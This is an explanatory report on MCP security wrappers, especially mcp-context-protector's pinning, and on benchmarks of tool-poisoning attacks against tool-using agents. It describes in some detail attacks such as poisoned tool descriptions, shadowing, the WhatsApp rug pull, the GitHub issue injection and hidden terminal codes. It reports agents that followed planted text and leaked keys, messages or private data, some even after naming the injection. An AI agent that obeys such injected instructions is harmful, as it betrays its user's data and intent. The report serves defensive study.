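# Security wrappers for MCP servers: how they guard tool-using agents, and how well they work

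## What is an MCP server, and what does a security wrapper do?

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that AI applications use to find and call outside tools, such as a calendar, a database or a weather service. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, published it in November 2024. ChatGPT, Cursor, Gemini, Microsoft Copilot and Visual Studio Code have since adopted it, according to an Anthropic announcement cited in TechInformed's *NSA warns enterprises over security gaps in AI agent protocol*. The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) calls it the de facto standard for this kind of connection.

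A language model by itself only produces text. Tools let it act, and a model that uses tools to work through a task is usually called an agent. MCP servers are the programs that offer these tools. The text they send to the model can steer it. A security wrapper is a program that relays messages between the agent's application and one server, and it can check, block or change a message on the way.

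### One request, step by step

Suppose a user asks an assistant for the weather in New York. The application they are using, perhaps a desktop chat program or a code editor, is the *host*, and it contains the model. A *server* offers one or more *tools*, which are functions the model can request by name. The host runs a separate *client* for each server, and the client only handles communication over the protocol.

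The client first sends the server a `tools/list` request, and the server returns one entry per tool. The *Tools* page of the official Model Context Protocol specification (2026) gives an example entry with the name `get_weather`, the description "Get current weather information for a location" and an input schema, which formally defines the arguments the tool accepts. This schema has one argument, `location`, which has its own short description.

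The host now copies these names, descriptions and schemas into the model's context, the text that the model reads before it writes its next words. The context also contains the user's question and the tool lists of any other servers the host has made available. The server's text is therefore in the context before the model calls any tool.

The model finds a tool whose description fits the question and writes a request for `get_weather` with the location "New York". The protocol's maintainers recommend that a person always be able to refuse the request, and many hosts show a box with an "allow" button. If the user agrees, the client sends a `tools/call` message. The server looks up the weather and returns "72°F, partly cloudy". The host adds this result to the context, and the model uses it to write its answer.

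Besides tool descriptions and results, clients should pass a tool's error messages to the model so that it can correct the call and try again. A server can also offer "instructions", which are plain-language advice on how to use the server as a whole. Somebody else wrote all of this text, and the "allow" button covers only the call. A description can therefore influence the model even if the user never approves a call. Trail of Bits, a security research firm, named this *line jumping*. It makes tool poisoning (attack text planted in a tool's description or schema) hard to stop by asking the user for permission.

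### Local and remote servers

The messages travel over one of two standard transports. With stdio (standard input and output), the client launches the server as a subprocess on the user's machine, and the two exchange messages one per line. With Streamable HTTP, the server usually runs elsewhere, and the client sends each message as a web request to a single address. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Overview* of transports (2026), the messages mean the same on both. A guard that parses the messages can therefore apply the same checks to local and remote servers.

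The server's other abilities depend largely on where it runs. A local server is an ordinary program, usually running with the user's permissions. It can open files or network connections without sending an MCP message, so a guard that inspects only messages cannot detect this activity. A remote server has no such access to the user's disk, but its operator can change it at any time without the user installing anything.

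### Why a model cannot reliably tell data from instructions

A database can keep commands and data apart. The programmer sends a query containing a placeholder and supplies the value separately, so the database treats the value only as data and never as part of the command.

A language model has no enforced separation between instructions and data. It processes the developer's rules, the user's question, the tool descriptions and the tool results as one sequence, and all of it can affect the output. Hosts label the parts, and developers train models to give the user more weight than a tool result, but that training only makes the model more likely to do so and doesn't guarantee it. The same confusion can pass from one agent to the next. The NSA warns that systems further down a chain may treat an MCP agent's output as "executable prompts rather than passive content".

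Tool descriptions make the problem worse because they are supposed to contain instructions. The specification advises that a shopping-cart tool's description state how long a basket lasts, so that the model can see this when deciding whether to create one. A filter therefore cannot delete every sentence that tells the model what to do or expect without breaking legitimate tools. It has to distinguish the instructions that belong to the tool's work from those that don't, which requires interpreting their meaning.

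MCP's documentation, as quoted by the NSA, states that "MCP itself cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level". Enforcement is therefore up to whoever builds the hosts, clients and servers. A user who doubts a server and cannot rewrite the host can still put a security wrapper between the two.

### Wrappers, gateways and scanners

A wrapper sits between the host and one server and inspects the messages between them for as long as the server is in use. A gateway also relays live traffic, but it stands in front of many servers, often for a whole organisation, and may apply the same checks to all of them. A scanner reads a server's code or metadata at one moment, such as before installation, and reports what it finds, without relaying live traffic. If the server changes later, the scanner can detect the change only when someone runs it again.

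Vendors and critics use these labels loosely. Invariant Labs' mcp-scan has an inspect mode, which is a scanner in the sense above, and a proxy mode, which relays traffic. mbgsec's *We built the security layer MCP always needed* (2025) calls the wrapper used as the running example below a "security gateway", although each running copy guards a single server. The NSA recommends "MCP security scanning tools" for a different purpose, which is to search an organisation's network for MCP servers that lack a login, run outdated versions or operate without approval. Where a product sits and when it runs its checks are therefore better guides for a buyer than its name.

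In May 2026, the NSA described guards that relay MCP traffic as limited and still maturing. It said they may offer partial protection and advised particular care with sensitive data.

### The running example: mcp-context-protector

Cliff Smith of Trail of Bits announced the beta of a wrapper called mcp-context-protector on 28 July 2025, after the firm had published a series of posts describing attacks on MCP. In *We built the security layer MCP always needed* (2025), he argues that the check belongs where a server's text enters the model's context, because that is where the danger arises. A scanner might find a poisoned description in the first version a user installs but miss one that arrives with an update.

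The wrapper blocks a new server until the user has read and approved its configuration, and it blocks later changes until the user approves those too (this is called pinning). The user can also have the wrapper send every tool result to a guardrail, a program that checks text for attacks, and hold back whatever the guardrail flags. Another option makes terminal control characters visible, since attackers can use them to hide text from someone reading it in a terminal.

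Installing the wrapper means changing the entry that tells the host how to start the server. Adapted to a local weather server, the entry for Claude Desktop in the project's README, Trail of Bits' *mcp-context-protector*, looks like this:

```json
{
  "mcpServers": {
    "weather": {
      "command": "/path/to/mcp-context-protector.sh",
      "args": ["--command", "/path/to/node /path/to/weather/server.js"]
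    }
  }
}
```

With the entry above, Claude Desktop starts the wrapper, which then starts the weather server. Without the wrapper, `command` would hold the path to Node, the program that runs the server's script, `args` would hold the path to the script, and Claude Desktop would start the server directly. The wrapper acts as a server to the host and as a client to the weather server, so neither program needs any modification. For a remote server, the option `--url` with the server's address replaces the launch command.

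When the user now asks about New York, the wrapper fetches the tool list and forwards the description of `get_weather` only if it matches what the user approved. It then relays the call. Scanning of results is off by default, so the result passes through a guardrail only if the entry names one.

This arrangement has two limits. First, the wrapper protects a server only if someone has rewritten that server's configuration entry. The project supplies a command that finds the configuration files of six common hosts and helps add the wrapper to them, but it does not automatically detect files in project folders, so servers configured there can easily stay unguarded. Second, the wrapper has access only to its own server's traffic, while the conversation stays in the host. Trail of Bits acknowledges that the wrapper therefore cannot determine whether a call fits what the user wanted.

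### What the July 2026 revision changed

The protocol's maintainers published a new revision of the specification on 28 July 2026, the largest since the launch. It was still the latest version on 3 September, according to Granados (2026) in *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, a post for the Agentic AI Foundation. The revision keeps the basic exchange of `tools/list` and `tools/call` but changes how clients list tools and how they learn that a list has changed.

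Under the previous revision of the protocol, a client opened with a handshake, and a remote server could tie the client to a session. The current revision removes both. Every request now carries its own protocol version and the client's capabilities, so any copy of a remote server can answer it. A client can request the server's instructions, name and capabilities up front with a separate message, `server/discover`. The Model Context Protocol's *Discovery* page (2026) warns that clients should not base security decisions on the name, because servers report it themselves and the protocol does not verify it.

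According to the Model Context Protocol's changelog (2026), a server's tool list may no longer differ from one connection to the next, although it may still vary with the user's permissions and change over time. Servers should return the tools in a fixed order. Each list also comes with a hint about how long it stays fresh, which is five minutes in the specification's weather example, and another about whether different users may share a stored copy. A client may skip fetching the list again while it is fresh. The stable list slightly helps a guard that compares lists with an approved copy, though a malicious server can ignore the rule.

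A server can announce changes to its tool list by sending `notifications/tools/list_changed`. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Subscriptions* page (2026), it may now send this notification only to clients that have opened a stream with `subscriptions/listen` and requested that type.

According to its README, the wrapper mcp-context-protector checks a server's configuration when a connection starts and again when a change notice arrives. A version for the new protocol revision would have no handshake to mark the start of a connection, and would receive change notices only if it subscribed to them. Even then, it would rely on an untrusted server to announce its own changes. A safer design checks every list that passes through for changes, without relying on notices.

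Wrappers will have to handle both the 2025 protocol and the new one for some time. The official software kit for TypeScript, a language many developers use to write servers, still uses the 2025 protocol unless the developer opts in to the new one, as the Model Context Protocol's *Supporting protocol revision 2026-07-28* explains.

The revision also requires HTTP requests to name the operation and the tool in their headers. According to the Model Context Protocol's release post (2026), this lets gateways route and authorise requests without opening the message body. A gateway can therefore block a particular tool using the headers alone, but a guard that judges the wording of a description or a result still has to read the body.

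### How to measure a guard

Tests of wrappers and guardrails report three figures again and again. The numbers in the examples here are invented.

The *attack success rate* is the share of attack attempts that reach the attacker's goal, as the test defines that goal. If testers make 200 attempts and 30 succeed, the rate is 15%. The rate depends heavily on the test's definition. One test may count a success as soon as the model requests the wrong tool, while another counts only cases in which private data leaves the machine, so the same agent will look much safer in the second test.

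The *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless items that the guard flags as attacks. A guard that flags 20 of 1,000 harmless tool results has a rate of 2%. At that rate, if an agent receives 300 harmless results a day, the guard would raise about six false alarms daily, each of which somebody has to look at or learn to ignore. Judging a guard requires this rate as well as the attack success rate, because a guard that blocks everything lets no attack through but is useless.

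*Latency overhead* is the time the wrapper adds to a tool call. If a call takes 400 milliseconds directly and 460 through the wrapper, the overhead is 60 milliseconds, or 15%. For a local call that takes 40 milliseconds directly, the same 60 milliseconds would be an overhead of 150%, so a percentage means little unless the direct call time is also given.

Trail of Bits' announcement of mcp-context-protector argues for the wrapper based on where the wrapper sits in the message flow and reports none of these figures.

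## Which attacks must a wrapper stop, and how often do they succeed without one?

Hostile text can reach a model from an MCP server by four routes. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) describes three: tool descriptions, which the model reads while it plans; the descriptions inside input schemas, which it reads while it fills in a call's arguments; and tool results. The fourth is the server's instructions. According to Trail of Bits' announcement of mcp-context-protector, the wrapper pins both these instructions and tool descriptions, and can scan them.

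Instructions, descriptions and schemas change rarely, so a person can read and approve them once. Results are new with every call, and few users will read them all before the model does, so most of the checking has to be automatic.

### Poisoned tool descriptions

The security company Invariant Labs named tool poisoning in its post *MCP Security Notification* (2025), which also reports a test of the attack on the code editor Cursor. The company built a server with a single tool that adds two numbers. The tool's description also contained an instruction to open certain files on the user's machine and pass their contents in a spare argument. The files included Cursor's own MCP configuration file, which typically stores credentials for other servers, and the user's private SSH key, which programmers use to log in to remote computers. Cursor's agent read the files and sent their contents to the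 malicious server.

The user asked for a sum and got one. Cursor requested permission for the call, but its dialog showed a simplified summary and even the expanded view hid the key, so the user could approve the call without knowing the key was included.

An attacker can put the same kind of text in the input schema, where each argument has its own description. A guard that reads only each tool's main description would miss it.

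The agent in the Cursor test called the poisoned tool, but the attack can work without that call. Trail of Bits' *Jumping the line* (2025) gives an example in which a tool's description falsely claims that the user's operating system needs a certain prefix on every shell command. The prefix opens the user's home directory to every account on the machine. Claude Desktop and the other applications the firm tested followed the instruction while using other tools. Trail of Bits treats line jumping and tool poisoning as two names for the same weakness.

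Here the harmful command may well appear in an ordinary approval request. Trail of Bits doubts that this helps much. Many developers let their editor run commands without asking, and people tend to consult an assistant about things they don't know well, so they may not spot one bad fragment in an otherwise sensible command.

A poisoned description can also stay inactive until something triggers it. Trail of Bits' *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history* (2025) describes one that makes the model forward the whole conversation so far to the attacker, but only when the user types a common phrase such as "thank you". The chat looks normal until then, so a trial period without incident is weak evidence that a server is safe.

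### One server misdirecting another server's tools

The tool lists of all connected servers share one context, so text from one server can change how the model uses another server's tools. Invariant Labs calls this *shadowing* and tested it by connecting Cursor to a trusted server for sending email and a malicious server for adding numbers. The malicious server's tool description contained a made-up technical reason for sending all email to one address. When the user asked the agent to email somebody else, it sent the email to the attacker.

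The agent's replies never mentioned the switch. The only trace was the recipient's address in the arguments of the email call. The malicious server did not appear in the call log, because the agent had no need to use it.

This attack is hard to stop with a wrapper that guards only one server. A wrapper in front of the email server would relay the call, because the call is well formed, the address is valid, and the wrapper has no access to the conversation in which the user named someone else. A wrapper in front of the malicious server has a better chance, because the poisoned description has to pass through it. If the user has left that server unguarded, inspecting the email server's descriptions won't reveal the attack, because nothing is wrong with them.

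### The WhatsApp case: a server that turned malicious after approval

In a rug pull, the server offers something harmless until the user approves it, then changes it. In April 2025, some hosts showed tool descriptions at installation, but according to Invariant Labs they did not tell users about later changes.

Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) combines a rug pull with shadowing. The user's agent, again in Cursor, was connected to a trusted server for reading and sending WhatsApp messages and to an attacker's server whose one tool returned a fact of the day. When the attacker's server first started, the tool's description was harmless, and the user approved it.

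On the second launch, the server returned a different description for the same tool. The new description contained instructions to replace the recipient in WhatsApp's send function with the attacker's number and append the user's earlier messages. The next time the user asked the agent to send a message, the agent followed these instructions. It never called the fact-of-the-day tool, and the data left through WhatsApp itself.

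Cursor's confirmation dialog showed a phone number without a contact name and a message that appeared to be just "Hi". The message history was far to the right of the visible text, and Cursor hid the scrollbar. A user who knows contacts by name had little reason to reject the message.

Invariant Labs points out that isolating the malicious server from the rest of the computer would not have prevented any of this, because the server only had to supply text. The attacker could also change the text briefly or only for selected users, which would make the attack hard to trace. The post shows that the attack can work but doesn't give a success rate, and the company advertised its own security products for agents alongside it.

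Pinning would have stopped the new description on the second launch, but many malicious servers may not behave this way. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* reports on a survey by the security vendor OX Security, which examined 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026. OX found prompt injection or tool poisoning in 22% of the MCP servers it flagged. It also found that 82% were malicious in the first version it observed. Some of these may have had a clean version before OX began looking. For the rest, a comparison with the first version would reveal nothing wrong, so only the user's initial review or a guardrail could catch the attack. A server can also turn harmful without changing its description, which leaves no new text to block.

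### The GitHub case: hostile content from an honest server

A server can deliver an attack without its operator's knowledge. GitHub stores programmers' code in public and private repositories, and anyone can post an "issue", such as a bug report, on a public one. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes an attack that used GitHub's official MCP server. The researchers planted instructions in an issue on a test user's public repository.

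The user then asked Claude 4 Opus, running in Claude Desktop, to look at the open issues. The agent called the GitHub server, which correctly returned the text of the issues, including the planted one. The agent followed the instructions in the planted issue. It read the user's private repositories and wrote what it found into a pull request (a proposed change) on the public repository, where anyone could read it. The leak included the names of private projects, a plan to move to South America and the user's salary.

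Claude Desktop asks for confirmation of each tool call by default, so an attentive user could have seen the agent open a private repository. Invariant Labs notes that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching, so they see only the request about bug reports and the finished job.

GitHub could not fix this by correcting its server, because the server had no fault. Pinning would not help either, since no description had changed. A wrapper would have to recognise the attack in the issue's text or restrict what the agent may do after reading it. Recognising the attack requires checking results, which mcp-context-protector does only if the user switches that feature on. In *GitHub MCP Exploited*, the software developer Willison attributes the danger to this one server combining access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions, and a way to send data out.

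Invariant Labs also tried an attack through tool results on WhatsApp, which it published two days after its first experiment. This one used no malicious server. The attacker sent the user a WhatsApp message, and when the agent listed recent chats, the message appeared in the tool result. The agent then leaked the user's contacts. This attack was harder to carry out than the one with the poisoned description, and the researchers had to adapt the text to work inside a tool result. They suggest that developers may train models to give tool results less authority than tool descriptions.

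### Text the user cannot see

Terminal programs use character sequences called ANSI escape codes to change colours or move the cursor. Trail of Bits' *Deceiving users with ANSI terminal codes in MCP* (2025) shows how a server can use these codes to hide text from the user while the model still receives it. The server can print words in the background colour, write over them or clear the screen after printing them. It can also display a link whose visible address differs from the real one.

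The firm tested version 0.2.76 of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent for the terminal, which did not filter these codes from tool descriptions or results. In one test, a tool returned a routine summary of the user's computers that included a sentence, invisible on the screen, about where to download software. When the user later asked a related question, the agent recommended the attacker's download server.

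Terminal codes can accompany an attack by any of the four routes. They matter most when a person reads a server's configuration to approve it, because the codes can hide text that the reviewer needs to see. They are also the easiest item on this list for a wrapper to handle. Every code begins with the same character, so a program can replace that character with a visible placeholder without judging what the text means.

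### The first large test: MCPTox, 2025

Demonstrations like these show what an attacker can do but not how often it works. In *MCPTox*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) made the first large measurement of how often tool poisoning succeeds. They collected the tool lists of 45 real MCP servers, 353 tools in all, and used language models to help write 1,348 attack cases. For each case, they added one poisoned tool to a server's genuine list, gave the agent a harmless request and recorded the tool calls it requested, including their arguments. They tested 20 model settings.

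On average, 36.5% of the attacks succeeded. The rate was highest against OpenAI's o1-mini, at 72.8%. Among the types of attack, those that altered an argument of a call the user wanted, such as an email's recipient, succeeded most often, at 46.7%. Attacks that made the agent call a different tool during a related task succeeded 26.7% of the time. Wang and colleagues think a changed argument is harder for the model to detect because the call still matches the request.

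Models rarely refused outright. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, in under 3% of cases. When an attack failed, the model had usually ignored the hostile text and carried on with the user's request.

More capable models were often more vulnerable. With reasoning mode on, 41.8% of attacks succeeded against the small model Qwen3-8b, compared with 14.0% with it off. Wang and colleagues argue that the attack exploits a model's skill at following instructions. That explanation was reasonable for the models they tested in 2025, but it doesn't fit the 2026 results below well.

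Wang and colleagues also moved attack texts from InjecAgent, an older benchmark that hides attacks in tool results, into tool descriptions, where almost none worked. They suspect that a tool result is more prominent to the model because it comes last in the context. Invariant Labs had guessed the opposite from its WhatsApp tests, where the description was the easier route. Neither team tested its explanation directly. Both experiments support the conclusion that an attack written for one route often fails on another, so a guard's success against poisoned descriptions is weak evidence of how it will handle hostile results.

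### The 2026 test with real tools

MCPTox recorded the tool calls that models requested but did not run them. Farooq Shaikh and Biagio Montaruli of the software company Dynatrace built a test that did run the tools, and they also examined whether agent frameworks offer any protection. A framework is a software library that developers use to build agents, and its code sits between the MCP connection and the model. Shaikh and Montaruli tested eleven frameworks and, as a baseline, OpenAI's programming interface with no framework. On 22–24 July 2026, they ran each of these twelve setups with 18 models and 45 attack scenarios, for a total of 9,720 combinations.

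Each agent could use a legitimate server, which offered tools to read, write and list files and to send web requests, and a malicious server, which supplied the poisoned text. A shared folder held a file with a planted secret. The researchers also ran a web server to collect data as an attacker would, and it logged every request it received. They gave each agent a harmless task, then compared its tool calls with the log.

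The attack succeeded in 2,113 of the 9,215 combinations that gave a valid result, or 22.9%. Shaikh and Montaruli sort these successes by the strength of the evidence:

| Evidence | Successes | Share of successes | Share of all valid results |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The secret arrived at the attacker's web server | 255 | 12.1% | 2.8% |
| The agent contacted that server, without the secret | 487 | 23.0% | 5.3% |
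| The agent issued a harmful tool call, with no contact logged | 1,371 | 64.9% | 14.9% |

The 12.1% is a share of the successful attacks. The planted secret verifiably reached the attacker in only 2.8% of all valid results, but the other cases were not all harmless. In 1,067 of the 1,371 cases without logged contact, the agent had called a tool on the malicious server, and the test version of that tool recorded the call and sent nothing onward. A real attacker running the server would receive whatever the agent put in the call. In another 290 cases, the agent read the secret file, which is a step towards a leak but not itself a leak.

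The measurement seems reliable within its scope. A second full run changed the overall rate by 0.1 percentage points, and the researchers checked 1,259 transcripts by hand.

The choice of model made by far the largest difference:

| Model | Successful attacks | Valid results | Attack success rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2 | 465 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 | 530 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10 | 527 | 1.9% |
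| DeepSeek-R1 | 19 | 534 | 3.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 22 | 534 | 4.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 44 | 354 | 12.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66 | 530 | 12.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77 | 530 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 114 | 527 | 21.6% |
| GLM-5 | 129 | 530 | 24.3% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 133 | 473 | 28.1% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 159 | 533 | 29.8% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 183 | 533 | 34.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 201 | 527 | 38.1% |
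| Mistral Large 3 | 233 | 533 | 43.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 233 | 529 | 44.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 235 | 533 | 44.1% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 245 | 493 | 49.7% |

Anthropic's newer models resisted attacks far better than its older ones, but Mistral Large 3 did worse than both its predecessor and the much smaller Ministral. Neither model size nor age explains the differences in the table. Shaikh and Montaruli think the most likely cause is how much effort each company puts into safety training, but they did not test this.

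A model can also recognise an attack and still carry it out. Claude Sonnet 5 failed only ten times, but in four of those cases it identified the text as a prompt injection and then made the harmful call. Claude Opus 4.8, by contrast, refused 223 times and cited the poisoned description as the reason.

The success rate also varied with the kind of attack. A scenario aimed at the arguments of a call had the highest rate of any class, 51.9%, which agrees with MCPTox. Ordinary poisoned descriptions, by far the largest class, succeeded in 27.2% of cases. Text in invisible Unicode characters never succeeded in 209 valid results. Terminal codes differ from invisible characters because they hide words from the user but leave them as plain text for the model. The rates for some rarer classes are less informative than the class names suggest. For example, the streaming and change-notice scenarios used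 a poisoned description that only made claims about those channels, and the test sent no attack through them.

### What the low rates do not guarantee

Claude Fable 5's 0.4% attack success rate excludes runs that ended in an error because the provider's content filter stopped the request before the model wrote anything. Counting all of these runs as successful attacks would raise the rate to 13.5%, but that would be harsh because a blocked request leaks nothing.

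An attack success rate can also be low because the model is poor at using tools, and may fail to carry out the attacker's instructions for the same reason it fails to carry out the user's. Shaikh and Montaruli did not measure whether each agent could complete its task when it was not under attack. The results for DeepSeek-R1 and Gemma 3 should be interpreted with particular care.

The test used the same scenarios for every model and based them on published techniques, which may have been in some models' training data. An attacker who keeps rewriting a text until it works on a particular model could succeed more often. Each scenario consisted of a single user request, and the test counted only data leaks, not damage such as deleted or altered files.

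Tests outside MCP suggest that tailoring an attack to a particular agent can raise its success rate. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) reports that the security firm Forever Security placed hostile text in the instruction files that coding agents look for in a folder. OpenAI's Codex ran the attacker's software in more than 90% of attempts. Claude Code was harder to fool, but the researchers found a different attack that redirected its connection and exposed the user's login token about half the time. These files reached the agents without passing through an MCP server, so an MCP wrapper would have had nothing to inspect.

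### Why the rates from the two tests are not comparable

MCPTox's 72.8% is the rate for its worst model, while the newer test's 22.9% is an average over all models, so the two figures don't show that agents have become three times safer. Shaikh and Montaruli recommend comparing the worst model in each test, which gives 72.8% for MCPTox and 49.7% for the newer test. The averages are 36.5% and 22.9%. Either comparison is fairer, but the two tests still measure different things.

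MCPTox counted an attack as a success when the model wrote a harmful request to a legitimate tool, even though no tool ran. The 2026 test was stricter in that the agent had to send the call, and the researchers looked for signs of a leak. But it was looser about calls to the malicious server's own tools, which were involved in about half of its successes. MCPTox counted an attack as a failure if the agent called the poisoned tool itself, because this was not stealthy, so its rule could have turned many of those successes into failures.

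The models and attack texts differed too. Only DeepSeek-R1 appears by name in both sets of results, with a rate of 70.9% in MCPTox and 3.6% in the later test. The two teams may have used different versions, or the model may readily write harmful requests but seldom get as far as a working call. The published figures are not enough to explain the gap, which is wide enough that the two headline numbers shouldn't be read as a trend.

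### What the agent frameworks contribute

Nine of the twelve configurations had overall rates between 23.4% and 26.1%. OpenAI's plain interface was among them at 25.3%, so most frameworks did about as well as no framework. Shaikh and Montaruli also read the frameworks' code and found that all of them pass tool descriptions to the model without checking the content, and that none compares a new tool list with an earlier one.

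Three frameworks stood apart, for reasons that had little to do with security design:

- AG2 had a rate of 4.6% because its way of running tools rarely completed the outgoing call. The model still produced the harmful request, so a small change to the software could undo this protection.
- Pydantic AI had a rate of 16.6% because it refuses to load two tools with the same name. Fourteen of the 45 scenarios reused the name of a legitimate tool.
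- smolagents had the highest rate, 34.4%. It presents tools to the model as pieces of Python code, and the researchers think that safety training on ordinary tool definitions carries over poorly to this format.

Individual models' rates varied more across configurations than the averages did. Llama 4 Maverick's rate varied by 36.5 percentage points across the nine similar configurations. The choice of framework may therefore still matter to a developer who has already picked a model, though the averages don't show which framework to use.

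The Agno framework can ask the user to confirm a call, and the smolagents framework can run code in a sandbox, but neither feature inspects the description that prompted the call. Shaikh and Montaruli also tried their own simple description scanner, which rejected fewer than half of the scenarios.

### Who takes responsibility

Before publishing, Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports to four organisations: two to LangChain and one each to Microsoft, deepset and the maintainers of the MCP software kit. The organisations rejected all five. LangChain replied that its library is meant to pass on exactly what the server provides and is the wrong place for validation. Microsoft replied about its AutoGen framework, a separate project from the AG2 version in the test, and said that its documentation describes MCP servers as trusted. deepset, which makes the Haystack framework, also expects users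 to vet their servers, but promised to make this clearer in its documentation.

These answers make some sense, because a library cannot fully protect someone who installs a malicious program. But vetting servers does not stop attacks like the one in the GitHub case, which came through a server that deserved the user's trust.

The protocol's latest revision, which appeared within a week of the test, leaves even more to developers. Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, argues that the revision moves enforcement from the protocol to the companies and programmers who use it. The maintainers of the MCP software kit told Shaikh and Montaruli that the protection against rug pulls is the host's review of tool calls. In the WhatsApp case, the host did offer the call for review, but the user saw a phone number and the word "Hi".

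## How does a wrapper stop a server from changing after it was approved?

A rug pull works because the user's approval still applies after the server changes the text that the user read. Christian Schneider's *Why MCP security is different* cites a 2025 finding by Elastic Security Labs that most MCP clients do not ask for approval again when a tool's description changes. Pinning detects such changes by comparing what the server sends later with the configuration that the user approved. The wrapper does not have to judge whether the new text is malicious, so an attacker cannot get past it with cleverer wording.

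The wrapper mcp-context-protector uses a form of pinning called *trust on first use*. SSH uses the same method when it stores a remote computer's key at the first connection and warns the user if the key later changes. The method detects changes well, but it gives no protection if the first connection was to an attacker.

### From first contact to approval

Trail of Bits describes the procedure in its announcement and README. Glama, a directory of MCP servers, publishes a copy of the wrapper's source code, which fills in the details.

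1. The host starts the wrapper, and the wrapper starts or contacts the server. It fetches the server's instructions and tool list and looks for the server in its database. A new server has no entry, so the wrapper withholds all of its tools. The host receives a single tool that belongs to the wrapper itself, `context-protector-block`. If the model calls it, the reply explains how the user can review the server.
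2. The user runs the wrapper from the command line with the option `--review-server`. The wrapper connects to the server and prints its instructions, tool descriptions and argument descriptions, with any terminal control characters made visible. The user can also have a guardrail check the text.
3. If the user approves, the wrapper stores the configuration in a file in the user's home folder. The user restarts the host, and the tools become available.
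4. At every later connection, the wrapper fetches the configuration again and compares it with the approved one.
5. During a connection, the server may send a notice that its tool list has changed. The wrapper then stops listing the server's tools until it has fetched and compared the new list, and sends the host a second notice so that the host can request the outcome.

Between these checks, the wrapper answers the host's list requests from its own copy. If a server rewrites a description without announcing it, the new text therefore cannot reach the model during that connection. The wrapper compares the descriptions again at the next connection.

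The user gives approval in a terminal, outside the chat. This is inconvenient, but it keeps the decision away from the model, which can check the wrapper's status but cannot approve anything. The published code has a small fault, in that the reply from `context-protector-block` includes an instruction to run `--list-server`, an option missing from Trail of Bits' README.

### What the wrapper compares

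For each tool, the wrapper computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any character of the hashed text changes. In the code on Glama, the hash covers the tool's name and description, the schema of its results, and each argument's name, description, type, permitted values and whether it is required. The wrapper hashes the server's instructions separately.

The wrapper looks up each tool by name and sorts its arguments before hashing, so a server can return tools or arguments in a different order without triggering a review. Any change in wording triggers one, even a corrected typo.

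Some tools take an argument that contains other arguments, each with a description. The code keeps only the outer level, so the hash doesn't cover the inner descriptions. This is safe because the wrapper also omits them when it rebuilds the schema for the host, so they never reach the model. However, the model may then lack information it needs to fill in a complicated call.

The wrapper identifies a server by its connection type and either its web address or the command that starts it, not by its name in the host's configuration file. If the command changes in any way, the wrapper treats the server as new, and the user has to review everything again. If an update replaces the program that the command runs but leaves the command unchanged, the wrapper treats it as the same server and checks only the server's configuration.

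### One tool or the whole server?

Trail of Bits' announcement and README differ on what the wrapper blocks after a change. According to the announcement, the wrapper withholds only new or altered tools, and blocks the whole server only if the server's instructions change. According to the README, any deviation from the approved configuration blocks tool calls until the user approves the new version.

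The published code matches the announcement. When the host requests the tool list, the wrapper includes only the tools whose hashes match. When the host calls a tool, the wrapper checks that tool's approval. The developers' tests on Glama follow the same rule and also allow a server to remove a tool without a new approval. In one test, the developers put the wrapper in front of a server with two tools, approve one, and confirm that the other is missing from the list and cannot be called. If a server's instructions change, the wrapper's code refuses every call, but the tests for this case check only the stored approvals.

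The one exception is that the wrapper blocks the whole server if a change leaves it with no approved tools. The attacker's server in the WhatsApp case had only one tool, so rewriting that tool's description would have triggered this block.

Other pinning wrappers also check each tool separately. MCPProxy's *Tool-Level Quarantine* describes a proxy that hashes each tool's name, description and input schema. The proxy marks a tool as "pending" if nobody has approved it yet and as "changed" if its hash no longer matches the approved one, and it blocks calls to tools in either state.

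### A worked example

Suppose a user has approved a weather server with three tools, `get_weather`, `get_forecast` and `get_alerts`, and has not switched on a guardrail. The server then changes three times, and the user reviews none of the changes.

| What the server does | Which tools the model receives |
|---|---|
| It still matches the approved configuration | `get_weather`, `get_forecast`, `get_alerts` |
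| It rewrites the description of `get_forecast` | `get_weather`, `get_alerts` |
| It adds a tool, `get_air_quality` | `get_weather`, `get_alerts` |
| It changes its instructions | only `context-protector-block` |

After the first two changes, the list doesn't show that a tool is missing, because the wrapper adds `context-protector-block` only when it blocks the whole server. If the model still calls `get_forecast`, perhaps because it used the tool earlier in the conversation, it receives an error stating that the tool is not approved. Otherwise, the user may notice only that the assistant has stopped offering forecasts.

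The third change takes effect at the next connection, because the wrapper's protocol version delivers instructions only in the opening handshake. From then on, the wrapper blocks calls even to the two tools that have not changed. The description of `context-protector-block` shows four blocked tools, but its reply to a call shows two out of four, so a user could reasonably conclude that the other two still work. The counts differ because the reply includes only tools whose own text is new or altered.

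The published code also never passes the server's instructions to the host, even if the user has approved them. Blocking the whole server is therefore not necessary to keep new instructions from the model. This omission also means that the host never receives an honest server's approved advice on how to use the tools.

### What pinning does not cover

Trail of Bits claims that a configuration change cannot bring new text into the model's context without manual approval, but the wrapper's code ensures this only for tool entries and instructions. A server can also offer *prompts*, ready-made messages for the user to pick from, and *resources*, documents or data for the host to load. The wrapper hides prompts until the user has approved the server, but it does not pin them, so later changes go through. It relays resources even from unapproved servers, which exposes hosts that load resources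 into the context automatically but not hosts that ignore them.

The wrapper also has to start a local server before it can read the configuration, so the program is already running while its tools are still blocked. It runs again during the review. Pinning protects the model's context but not the rest of the machine. Anyone who suspects the program should inspect it, or isolate it from their files, before connecting to it.

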